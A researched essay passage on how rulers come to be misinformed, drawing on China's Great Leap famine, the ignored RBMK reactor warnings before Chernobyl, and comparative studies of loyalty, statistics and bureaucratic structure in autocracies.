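The Chinese Communist Party imported Lysenko's biology along with other Soviet expertise, and by 1952 Chinese universities had largely stopped teaching genetics. The party then began to correct itself. It promised to let "a hundred schools of thought contend", and soon afterwards, in August 1956, Chinese geneticists and followers of Lysenko argued their cases at a symposium in Qingdao. The authorities declared no winner, and universities could teach genetics again. But in its Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, the party punished many people who had spoken freely, and Borinskaya and colleagues note that geneticists were soon persecuted again, along with other scientists.

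Mao's farming programme for the Great Leap included two methods with Soviet origins. In *close planting*, peasants sowed seed at several times the usual density, on Lysenko's theory that plants of the same species would not compete. In *deep ploughing*, they dug fields far below the normal depth, sometimes a metre or more, to encourage long roots. The crowded plants blocked one another's light, and the digging took huge labour and often buried the fertile topsoil.

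Mao also had encouragement from Qian Xuesen, an eminent scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but whose expertise was in rocketry, not agriculture. In a short newspaper article in June 1958, Qian calculated that if plants used 30 percent of the sunlight reaching a field, and people could eat a fifth of what grew, grain yields might be some twenty times the high figures farms were then reporting. His arithmetic was sound, but crops store only about 1 percent of the sunlight they receive. One of Mao's secretaries later recalled Mao saying that the article had helped convince him.

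### The yields that officials reported

In 1958 local officials began competing to announce miraculous harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists some of the records. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equivalent to 15 tonnes per hectare. By coincidence, Lysenko had promised Stalin the same yield from branching wheat. By 22 September the wheat record was 64 tonnes per hectare. The rice record rose from 25 tonnes in July to 453 on 5 September, or about 45 kilograms of rice per square metre. Some officials staged these harvests by moving ripe plants from many fields into one.

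All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data exaggerated their 1958 grain output. Shandong reported about four times its actual harvest and Sichuan reported twice its own, while Jilin, which exaggerated least, added 13 percent. The head of the national statistics bureau told his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them. Officers in Russia's FSB described a similar practice in 2022.

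Mao and his colleagues knew that the harvest figures were inflated. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The harvest was actually about 200 million tonnes. Prendergast's model of yes-men assumes that a boss can correct for flattery on average, but Fan and colleagues suggest that wishful thinking kept Mao from doing so. Mao worried about what to do with the supposed surplus and proposed planting less grain. In 1959 the area sown fell by about 10 percent, and yields fell too.

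Officials had seen sceptics punished. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who managed economic planning, had argued for slower growth, and in 1958 Mao made both confess their mistakes openly. Several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, while Mao promoted enthusiasts. Wu (2025) argues that local officials who survived the purges exaggerated their harvests to prove that they agreed with Mao.

### Peng Dehuai's letter at Lushan

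Mao seems to have understood at least part of the problem. In April 1959 he wrote to officials down to the level of village production teams, warning them against planting too densely and asking them to tell the truth. He acknowledged that pressure from above caused much of the lying.

Three months later Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, took him at his word. During a party meeting at Lushan in July, Peng wrote Mao a private letter that praised the achievements of 1958 before criticizing the fanaticism and false reports that came with them. Mao had the letter copied for everyone at the meeting, denounced Peng and soon replaced him as defence minister. A new campaign against "rightists" followed throughout the country.

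Historians disagree about what Peng told Mao. Meng, Qian and Yared write in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015) that Peng was the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, and that the government might have taken less grain that autumn if it had listened to him. Fan and colleagues say Peng's letter criticized exaggerated yields but did not mention famine. Peng may have said more in the discussions than he put in writing. Either way, a man Mao had known for decades warned him that the figures were false, and Mao treated the warning as an attack.

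After Lushan, local officials had even more reason to lie. Grain output fell by 15 percent in 1959, yet the government took at least 10 percent more grain from the countryside than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died of the famine in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates of the death toll for the whole famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

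According to Fan and colleagues, Mao did not learn until October 1960 of the mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died. He then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months of early 1961 in his home province of Hunan and learned more about how bad things were than he had from two years of official reports. The government imported nearly 6 million tonnes of grain that year and reversed most of its policies.

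### Did Beijing know?

Fan and colleagues used grain data from 1954 to 1966 to infer which levels of government knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959, provinces with worse famine were already selling more grain back to villages, but Beijing did not begin to take less from those provinces until 1961. They conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and Beijing did not.

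Beijing may instead have known and not cared enough to act. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely because peasants were the party's main supporters and Mao eventually changed course. But Beijing was partly responsible for its own ignorance. When a few provinces reported food shortages in 1959, it told them to find their own solutions, then accepted their later assurances that the problem was under control.

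### Ambition and the taking of grain

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, blame the ambition of provincial leaders. They compared leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were alternate members. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, explains why rank might matter. A full member could next rise only to the Politburo, which had about 20 seats, most of them held by veterans of the revolution. An alternate member had a more realistic hope of promotion to full membership, which brought much greater privileges and power.

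Provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher than those under full members, and roughly 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculate that rank alone explains 16.83 percent of the excess death rate. The party did not assign leaders to provinces at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kung (2014) tried to reduce this problem in *The Emperor Strikes Back* by comparing leaders just above and just below the line between full and alternate members, who should otherwise have been similar. The procurement gap between these leaders was about three times the gap between all full and alternate members.

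These leaders wanted promotion, as managers in any large company do. When they exaggerated their results, they could take food from the people they governed to make up the difference, a power that company managers don't usually have over their customers.

### Quotas that ignored the harvest

According to Meng and colleagues, the countryside still had enough grain for 2,329 calories per person per day after the government had taken its share of the 1959 harvest. They estimate that people needed only 804 to survive, so the grain must have been very unevenly distributed. In data from 19 provinces, they also found that death rates were higher in places that normally grew more food.

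Their explanation is that Beijing set each region's quota in advance, using production figures that were often two years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. In their example, a country has two farming regions and a city, and each needs 100 tonnes of grain. The government expects region A to produce 240 tonnes and region B 163, so it sets quotas of 106 for A and 29 for B, which would leave the two regions and the city with about 134 each. When the harvest is poor, the quotas stay the same. A produces 200 tonnes and keeps only 94, while B produces 136 and keeps 107. The more fertile region starves, although the country has 336 tonnes and needs only 300.

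To test this, Meng and colleagues estimated how much Beijing would have expected each province to produce between 1954 and 1964. They compared this with an estimate of actual production based on weather, land and population rather than official harvest reports. Death rates rose as output fell further below expectations. From this, they calculate that inflexible procurement explains 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths. Measures of political zeal, such as the scale of the 1957 purges, explained very little of the difference in deaths between provinces.

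Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were sometimes flexible. When floods ruined harvests in 1954 and 1956, the government took less from the affected provinces. Procurement followed output in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They conclude that Beijing could have adjusted the quotas but did not know it needed to. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are compatible. If officials exaggerate one year's harvest, they raise the next year's quota, and a rigid system then collects that quota.

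### Dividing the blame

| Cause | Study | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial leaders' career incentives | Kung and Chen | 17% of the excess death rate |
| Inflexible procurement | Meng and colleagues | 32–43% of famine deaths |
| False reports from officials | Fan and colleagues | No estimate |
| Close planting and deep ploughing | None | No estimate |

These shares can't be added together, because an ambitious official, a false report and an outdated quota could all contribute to the same seizure of grain. Hiroyuki Kasahara and Bingjing Li, who divide up the policies differently, attribute 12 percent of the excess deaths to grain exports and find that the overall rise in procurement rates between 1957 and 1959 had five times as large an effect.

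False science probably killed far fewer people directly. In *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attribute 61 percent of the fall in grain output to procurement that left peasants too hungry to work well and to the diversion of resources to industry. If they are right, bad farming methods, the weather and all other causes together account for the remaining 39 percent. By Meng and colleagues' figures, the countryside still had enough food on average, so the fall in output alone would not have caused mass starvation.

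The indirect harm may have been greater. A theory of heredity and a famous physicist's arithmetic helped Mao believe in impossible harvests, and as a result he cut grain planting and increased grain exports. In the Soviet Union, the worst famines had other causes. Collectivization and grain seizures had damaged farming before Lysenko had much influence, and the hunger they caused made Stalin more willing to listen to him.

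## Warnings about Soviet reactors before Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded, seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Specialists had discovered more than two years earlier that this button could briefly increase the reactor's power. Lysenko's critics had failed because Stalin sided against them. The reactor's critics faced no such opposition from a Soviet leader, but their warnings had almost as little effect.

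### Two faults and a safety margin

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design for generating electricity. Neutrons split uranium atoms in its fuel, and each split releases heat and more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Operators control this chain reaction by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core. Graphite blocks slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Water flowing past the fuel carries the heat away and also absorbs some neutrons.

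Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when water in an RBMK boiled, more neutrons remained, the power rose, and more water boiled. In most Western reactors, boiling weakens the reaction because the water slows the neutrons. Engineers measure such effects in multiples of β, the small fraction of neutrons that appear after a delay. These delayed neutrons keep changes in power slow enough to control. If an effect adds more than 1β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the power may multiply within a second.

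The RBMK's designers calculated that if the core lost all its water, the effect on reactivity would reach 2β and then reverse, so the reactor would shut itself down. Later calculations put the effect at about 5β, with no reversal. Measurements that began in 1973 at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had already shown the steam effect growing to about 5β as the fuel aged. These figures come from a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, reprinted in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

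The second fault was in the control rods. Below the absorber, each rod carried a length of graphite called a displacer, which kept water out of the channel when operators raised the absorber. When the rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core before any absorber got there. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom sped up. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to fill the gap, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

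The danger depended on how many control rods the operators had already raised. The *operating reactivity margin* expresses the absorbing power still in the core as a number of fully inserted rods, counting a partly inserted rod as a fraction of one. Calculations made after the accident show how an emergency shutdown affected the reactor at different margins.

| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
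|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Slowed the reaction strongly |
| About 15 rods | Slowed it by less than 1β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Sped it up for the first eight seconds |

A low margin also made the steam effect stronger. Operators had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15, but they thought this rule was meant to help them keep the power even across a very large core. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

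### The Leningrad accident of 1975

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed in the first RBMK at Leningrad, and radioactive material escaped. The operators had let the reactivity margin fall well below the equivalent of 15 control rods. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. But in May 1976 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design, set up a commission, and the commission's recommendations suggest that its members knew the design was at fault.

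The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, argued that the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system. The commission recommended that the reactor's design institute check the Kurchatov Institute's calculations and propose a response. Ten years later, the control rods at Chernobyl still took 18 seconds to go in.

In 1976 the authorities decided to use slightly richer fuel and to install automatic controls for different parts of the core, but the steam effect again approached 5β as the new fuel aged. The 15-rod limit was also introduced after this accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nobody told the people in charge of running other RBMKs what had really happened at Leningrad, so they didn't know the reason for the limit.

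### Critics inside the Kurchatov Institute

The historian David Marples, quoted by Russian Life (2016), writes that several Kurchatov scientists expressed concern about the RBMK. V. P. Volkov headed the institute's group on the safety of these reactors. Five days after the explosion, he wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Alexandrov, blaming the reactor's design and a poor understanding of its physics, not the operators. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. He identified both the steam effect and the faulty rods within days, which suggests that he already knew about them.

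In a 1987 report, Volkov blamed the reactor's scientific managers. He complained that they had done very few studies of the core, disregarded conflicting results and given the designers incorrect methods of calculation. He concluded that an accident like Chernobyl had been inevitable. But the institute had approved the reactor, and a critic inside it had to persuade its director, Alexandrov. Alexandrov also chaired the government's council on nuclear power, which discussed the accident twice in June 1986 and attributed it entirely to the staff.

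### What the KGB reported

The KGB, the Soviet security service, watched the construction of Chernobyl closely. Its declassified files include a 1973 report on building code violations, according to Euromaidan Press' *Chornobyl nuclear disaster was tragedy in the making, declassified KGB files show*. In December 1978 the KGB head in Chernobyl district warned his superiors in Kiev that poor construction would lead to accidents (Klockko 1978, *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*).

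Two months later the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, raised the matter in a memo to the party's Central Committee. The KGB's *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979) lists faults in the second reactor's buildings, such as pillars in the generator hall up to 100 millimetres out of line. According to an editor's note in *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl*, the Central Committee filed the memo away. But the energy ministry's reply, printed with the memo in *Construction Flaws*, shows that a deputy minister's commission inspected the site within two weeks. The reply concerns the first reactor, although Andropov had written about the second.

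A district officer's complaint had therefore reached the top of the party and led to an inspection in less than three months, which is about as fast as a ruler could expect. But the crooked pillars it reported did not cause the explosion. A KGB officer could see and measure the pillars himself, but he depended on specialists to tell him about the physics of the core.

Some specialists told the KGB that they doubted the reactors' reliability. In August 1984 Colonel Turko (1984) passed on these doubts and asked what measures the authorities were taking in the new reactors. *Chernobyl tragedy in documents and materials*, a collection of KGB files, describes another report, from that October, on faults in the station's design. It also lists 29 emergency shutdowns between 1977 and 1981, only eight of them caused by staff. Officials had repeatedly complained about unreliable control equipment to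 Soyuzatomenergo, the organization that ran the power stations, and to the institute that designed the station, but neither had solved the problem.

In September 1982 a fuel channel broke in Chernobyl's first reactor. The head of the KGB in Kiev, Vakuylenko (1982), reported that replacing it would take about five days. According to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), the energy ministry never established the cause but removed the chief engineer and reprimanded the director. Other managers could see that they might be punished for an accident, but they could learn nothing from the case about how to prevent one.

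### The letters about the control rods

In November and December 1983, physicists starting up two new Soviet reactors found that lowering the control rods could speed up the reaction. One reactor was at Ignalina in Lithuania, and the other was the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, which later exploded.

The chief designer may have suspected the problem earlier. In February 1977 he had proposed a partial remedy, in which short rods would enter the bottom of the core during an emergency shutdown. Most RBMKs, including the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, were never fitted with these rods.

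The commissions overseeing the two start-ups proposed new rods with no water beneath them. Until these were ready, they proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully raise. On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown from reduced power might speed up the reaction. It added that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations".

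On 2 February 1984 the design institute told other organizations and every power station with an RBMK that it intended to restrict the control rods. Operators would be able to withdraw at most 150 fully and would have to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. This would have been weak protection, because Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 211 rods, which left 61 to be kept in the core. At half a metre into a seven-metre core, those 61 were equivalent to about four fully inserted rods, far below the existing minimum of 15.

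Nobody added even this restriction to the operating rules. The IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten", and that many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. In December 1984 Alexandrov's council approved measures to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules, but its experts had ignored some of the reactor characteristics that mattered in the 1986 accident.

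Staff at the plants had therefore heard about a planned restriction, but the operators did not know why it was needed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the RBMK's documentation did not include a warning that a low reactivity margin could cause the shutdown system to raise the reactor's power. Most discussions of bad advice concern what subordinates hide from a ruler, but in this case superiors did not pass a warning down to the operators, who needed it most.

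### Why the warnings stopped

Secrecy kept reactor operators from learning what the experts knew. Chernobyl's operators, for example, did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. Even the reactor's chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, could not speak freely. In 1979 a party journal published a discussion about building nuclear power stations in densely populated areas. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, later told colleagues that "they gagged Academician Dollezhal" (Chernyaev 1986, *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*).

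The designers also judged their own work. Soviet rules allowed a reactor to depart from the nuclear safety standards if its designers listed each departure and the regulator approved it. Shteynberg's commission found that Chernobyl's fourth reactor broke nine articles of these rules, but the designers had listed none, so the regulator had none to reject. The regulator was also a division of the ministry responsible for the design until about 1983, and even afterwards it lacked the independence and resources to challenge the designers.

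One participant in the later Soviet reassessment told Nuclear Engineering International that "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" had made the nuclear establishment overconfident and even arrogant. Its scientists owed much of their standing to the bomb. That standing had helped them shelter geneticists from Lysenko, but it also protected their reactor from criticism.

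Making the reactors safer would have meant less electricity or higher costs. The steam effect was so strong partly because the designers wanted to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel. They also designed the protection system to reduce power gradually in most emergencies, because a sudden shutdown could deprive the grid of a large part of its supply. At the power stations, rewards and penalties encouraged staff to put output before safety.

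Demand for electricity also affected the night of the accident. Chernobyl's engineers had planned to test whether a turbine that had lost its steam could power the pumps as it slowed down. At 2 p.m. on 25 April the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor kept running at half power for another nine hours. A new shift, which had not prepared properly for the test, took over at midnight.

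Some of those who failed to act sincerely underestimated the danger. Models that could simulate the whole core became available only shortly before the accident. Shteynberg's commission thought the designers knew about the reactor's dangerous characteristics but had never calculated the possible consequences and did not realize they could be disastrous. Soviet military reactors had run for many years without an accident, which encouraged specialists to think that good instructions were enough to keep a reactor safe. Someone who believed this could honestly treat a letter about the rods as routine.

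### What the Politburo heard in July 1986

Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, reported to the Politburo, the party's leading committee, on 3 July. He called the operators' mistakes the key cause but also described the reactor's faults. He said that the steam effect was twice as strong as the designers had projected and that the rods could strengthen it as they began to enter the core. A group of experts had found that the RBMK did not meet modern safety requirements, and he recommended that the country stop building new stations with it.

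Shcherbina also told the Politburo that the regulator worked poorly and that the energy ministry's governing board had not discussed nuclear safety since 1983. One of the designers, Ivan Yemelyanov, had tried to persuade the inquiry that a pump or pipe had failed, but investigators had found all the pumps in place.

The leaders could have learned about both faults from the specialists' letters of 1983 and 1984. They got the information within ten weeks once the Chernobyl explosion had made them ask.

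On 19 July the Politburo publicly blamed the accident on gross negligence and a badly prepared experiment (Los Angeles Times, 1986). It also dismissed four officials, including the head of the regulator and Yemelyanov, deputy director of the design institute (Papers Past's *'Gross breaches' caused accident*). The dismissals suggest that the Politburo took the design faults more seriously than it publicly implied.

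### How the official explanation changed

In August 1986 Soviet experts presented their account of the accident to foreign specialists in Vienna. *The Accident at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986) gave the main cause as an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff. *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* (Los Angeles Times) noted that the experts acknowledged the steam effect. But they did not reveal the fault in the rods, which Shcherbina had described to the Politburo seven weeks earlier.

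The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, found this account plausible. It based INSAG-1, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), largely on what the Soviet experts had said.

Some foreign analysts then used the Soviet data but could not reproduce the power surge from the steam effect alone, so they suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault at a conference in 1987. After Shteynberg's report, INSAG revised its account in *The Chernobyl Accident*, usually called INSAG-7.

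| Issue | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Broke the rules | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Switching off emergency cooling | Broke the rules | The chief engineer could allow it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the shutdown signal from the turbines | Cost the last chance to save the reactor | The rules required it at low power, and the signal might itself have destroyed the reactor |
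| Letting the margin fall too low | Broke the rules | Broke the rules, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was |
| Lowering the control rods | Did not mention the fault | Probably a decisive factor |

INSAG-7 still criticizes the operators. When they could not restore the power to the planned 700 megawatts or more, they changed the procedure on the spot and ran the test at 200. They had also raised almost all the control rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed parts of this account in Nuclear Engineering International. He said the power had not risen before the operator pressed the shutdown button. Shteynberg's commission agreed with him on this, but could not establish why the operator pressed it.

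### A collective leadership and an American comparison

The Soviet Union had no personalist ruler between 1975 and 1986. Leonid Brezhnev, who led it until 1982, took none of the eight steps towards personal rule, and the party could have dismissed him as it had Khrushchev. A failure of this kind can therefore happen even when others can overrule the ruler. The designers' interest in defending their reactor explains their conduct better than fear of Brezhnev would.

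The same failure can also happen outside a dictatorship. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators saw the water level rising in one tank and concluded that the system had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency supply. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at its manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel.

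The company had still sent its customers no new instructions when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. The United States had a private manufacturer, a free press and a regulator outside the industry, which had also investigated Davis-Besse. The warning still did not reach the people who needed it, which supports the view that any large organization can fail to pass on bad news.

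The two countries differed more in what they disclosed afterwards. John Kemeny's presidential commission published the story of Davis-Besse and the engineer's memo in October 1979, seven months after the Three Mile Island accident. The Soviet authorities took about four years to admit the fault in the rods to foreign experts, and fifteen years after the Leningrad accident, Shteynberg's commission was still disputing the official explanation of it. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, a Soviet scientist asked why foreigners were entitled to know more about Chernobyl than Soviet citizens were.

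The Soviet Union and the United States also treated operators differently. A Soviet court sentenced Dyatlov to ten years in prison, of which he served three. Edward Frederick, an operator at Three Mile Island, was not prosecuted. He later wrote that no operator should ever face "a situation which an engineer has not previously analysed".

Less than a month and a half after the explosion, Soviet engineers announced that they would raise the minimum margin to 30 rods, add absorbers to the core and keep almost all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside it. They later replaced the rods and installed a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. They could hardly have planned the first changes so quickly without already understanding much of what was wrong.

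The IAEA found that American companies and regulators made far-reaching changes after Three Mile Island, but that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident. Openness allowed other plants to learn from the Three Mile Island operators' mistake within months, although it had not protected those operators themselves. Chernobyl's operators had more than ten years to learn from what happened at Leningrad, but nobody told them about it.

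## Whether personalist regimes receive worse information than others

Historians study Chernobyl, China's famine and Putin's invasion because they went badly. Suppose officials soften bad news before 80 percent of major decisions, regardless of how those decisions turn out. Someone who looked only at disasters would find that softened reports preceded 80 percent of them and might blame the reports, even though softened reports also preceded 80 percent of the successes. Successes also leave fewer records, because no commission investigates when a minister quietly talks a ruler out of a war.

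Comparative studies can avoid this problem by counting promotions or checking official figures across many cases. But most measure whom a ruler appoints or what his government publishes, which is only indirect evidence of what his advisers tell him.

### Loyalty and ability in appointments

If rulers prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates to able ones, their promotions should reflect it. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, a draft of a study published in 2024, Mattingly (2022) examined the careers of 674 senior Chinese officers between 1978 and 2019. He counted an officer as tied to a top leader if the two had served in the same military region, district or office at the same time. The table gives the share of officers who became full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

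| Trait | Officers without it | Officers with it | Gap after allowing for other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader | 21% | 41% | 15 points |
| College or military academy | 16% | 29% | 9 points |
| Combat experience | 19% | 50% | 24 points |

China's leaders evidently valued both loyalty and competence, and combat experience made more difference than a tie to a top leader. In ordinary periods, only 21 percent of the generals on the Central Committee had such a tie. The share rose to 39 percent around the party congresses of 1987 and 2012, when the leadership was divided. Around the 1997 congress, when China and the United States were in conflict over Taiwan, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 percent.

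The increase in loyalists under domestic threat fits Egorov and Sonin's argument that rulers with more to lose choose safer subordinates. But in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, Jetter and Swasito (2024) reproduced Mattingly's main results and then found that the estimated effect of domestic threat changed substantially, and even switched sign, when they used other data to define the periods of threat. In his *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, Mattingly questions the quality of those data but grants that threat is hard to measure. He had only two periods of domestic threat, so the result depends heavily on which years are classified as threatening.

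Mao is a better test of the theory, because few of the leaders in Mattingly's study had nearly as much personal power. *Mao's last revolution* (Bai and Zhou, 2019) used biographies of Central Committee members from 1945 to 1982. A conference version of the study reports that mediocre members often replaced competent ones during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. It attributes this to Mao having more at stake once the new regime was established, which made able colleagues look more like challengers than helpers.

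Able subordinates are less dangerous if the ruler trusts them for other reasons. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014), in *Political Selection in China*, followed 187 provincial leaders in office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if he and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, which decides these promotions, had once worked in the same branch of the party or government. When a province's economic growth was one standard deviation higher, a connected leader's yearly chance of promotion rose by 5.3 percentage points more than an unconnected leader's. This is a large difference, since the average chance was only 7 percent. Leaders whose provinces grew slowly had little chance of promotion whatever their connections.

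Jia and colleagues explain this with a model in which top leaders benefit from an able colleague only while they remain in power. Suppose a leader has a 90 percent chance of keeping power if he promotes a former workmate and a 60 percent chance if he promotes a stranger. Extra ability that would be worth 10 to him in office is then worth 9 in the workmate and 6 in the stranger. He therefore has more reason to reward ability in people he trusts.

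Connections might instead improve the leader's information. He probably talks more often to former workmates, so he may know better whether growth in a province one of them runs came from skill or luck. That advantage should fade as a provincial leader's record gets longer, but Jia and colleagues found no sign that it did. They found stronger support for the loyalty explanation, because the combined effect of connections and growth was larger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron and so less likely to be a rival.

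This happened under a collective leadership, which reportedly made decisions by consensus. A personalist ruler might do the same with people he trusts, but he may have fewer of them, particularly after a purge.

Other rulers manage loyalty by choosing where to post officers. In *The Strategic Shuffle*, Hassan (2017) studied 8,000 local security appointments in Kenya in the 1990s, when President Daniel arap Moi had to win elections. The government sent officers from Moi's ethnic group to swing areas and kept officers from the opposition's groups out of those areas. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Hassan's later work on about 20,000 postings between 1963 and 2012 found that the largest rival group still made up 10 percent of the security apparatus. Kenyan presidents therefore had not packed the services with their own people. But if the officers in swing areas also reported on local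 opinion, the president would have relied mainly on his supporters for news of the places where he most needed to know who opposed him.

The people who gather intelligence may also be less able than their colleagues. Mattingly cites research by Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel on Argentina under military rule, where the least capable officers joined the secret police, partly because they had poor prospects elsewhere. Zakharov explains the loyalty of mediocre subordinates in a similar way. But a junta ruled Argentina, so the problem isn't unique to personalist regimes.

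### Official growth and night lights

Studies of economic statistics come closer to measuring false information. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared countries' official growth with satellite records of their light at night. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and officials can't easily falsify it. If the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, autocracies are probably exaggerating.

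Using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, a true rate of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. After twenty years at these rates, the economy would have grown by 49 percent, but official figures would show growth of 70 percent.

The same amount of growth can produce more light in one country than in another, because a new factory may emit more light than a new bank. Martinez allowed for many such differences, and the gap remained. It was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. He told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies do not inflate figures that outsiders can check, such as those for international trade. The exaggeration is mostly in public investment and government consumption,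 which no outsider verifies. Honest mistakes would be unlikely to follow this pattern.

The ruler may know the true figures, though. He may have ordered his statisticians to add a point to growth to deceive a foreign lender, or provincial officials may have added it to win promotion, deceiving him as officials deceived Mao in 1958. Satellite data can't show which happened. One kind of deception can also lead to the other. Stalin's regime executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results, which gave their successors reason to send it figures it would like.

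Chinese growth figures raise the same doubt about the promotions that Jia and colleagues studied. After allowing for differences between provinces and years, they found a correlation of only about 0.1 between official growth and growth in night lights. They argue that the official figures are still informative, partly because the national statistics bureau runs its own surveys. Yearly changes in light are also a rough measure. But provincial leaders may have won some of their promotions by overstating growth.

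Martinez classified countries with Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties, which does not separate personalist rulers from party committees. Blattman and colleagues do separate them, and found that between 1961 and 2010 growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. Bad information is one of several explanations they suggest, but their evidence points to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. Any of these could result from a ruler being misinformed or from a well-informed ruler robbing the country.

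### How leaders connect their agencies

A leader can have honest and able subordinates in every agency and still be badly informed if the agencies don't share what they know. Suppose an army correctly reports that it can capture a border province in ten days, provided the neighbour's ally stays out. The foreign ministry knows the ally will intervene, but nobody has told it about the plan. The ruler therefore expects an easy war, even though none of the reports he received was false.

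The political scientist Tyler Jost blames such arrangements for many miscalculations in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024). In what he calls an integrated system, agencies take part in the leader's decisions and share information with one another. In a siloed system, they have access to the leader but not to one another's information. In a fragmented system, the leader largely excludes them from decisions. Integrated systems give the best advice because each agency can challenge the others' claims. But they also make the bureaucracy more powerful, so a leader who fears his officials may accept worse information in return for safety. In an earlier paper, which Mattingly cites, Jost argued that for this reason Chinese leaders were especially likely to miscalculate during struggles within the party.

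Jost combines a cross-national data set with studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. His explanation applies to democracies too, because elected leaders can fear that their bureaucracies will leak damaging information or side with a rival. Personalist rulers usually have more to fear and nobody to stop them from breaking up the system. Putin hid his invasion plan from most of his government, and Saddam forbade his intelligence services to interpret American politics.

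The weakness of this approach is that losing a conflict is only a rough sign that a leader was misinformed, because a well-informed leader can lose a reasonable gamble and a badly informed one can be lucky. Leaders also choose their institutions, so the insecurity that makes a leader separate his agencies may itself lead him to take risks.

### China's military purges from 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping has removed most of the officers who could tell him whether his army is ready for war. In July 2023 he replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and that October he dismissed his defence minister, Li Shangfu. In October 2025 the authorities announced the expulsion of nine generals from the party, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation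 of Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman and China's most senior uniformed officer, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

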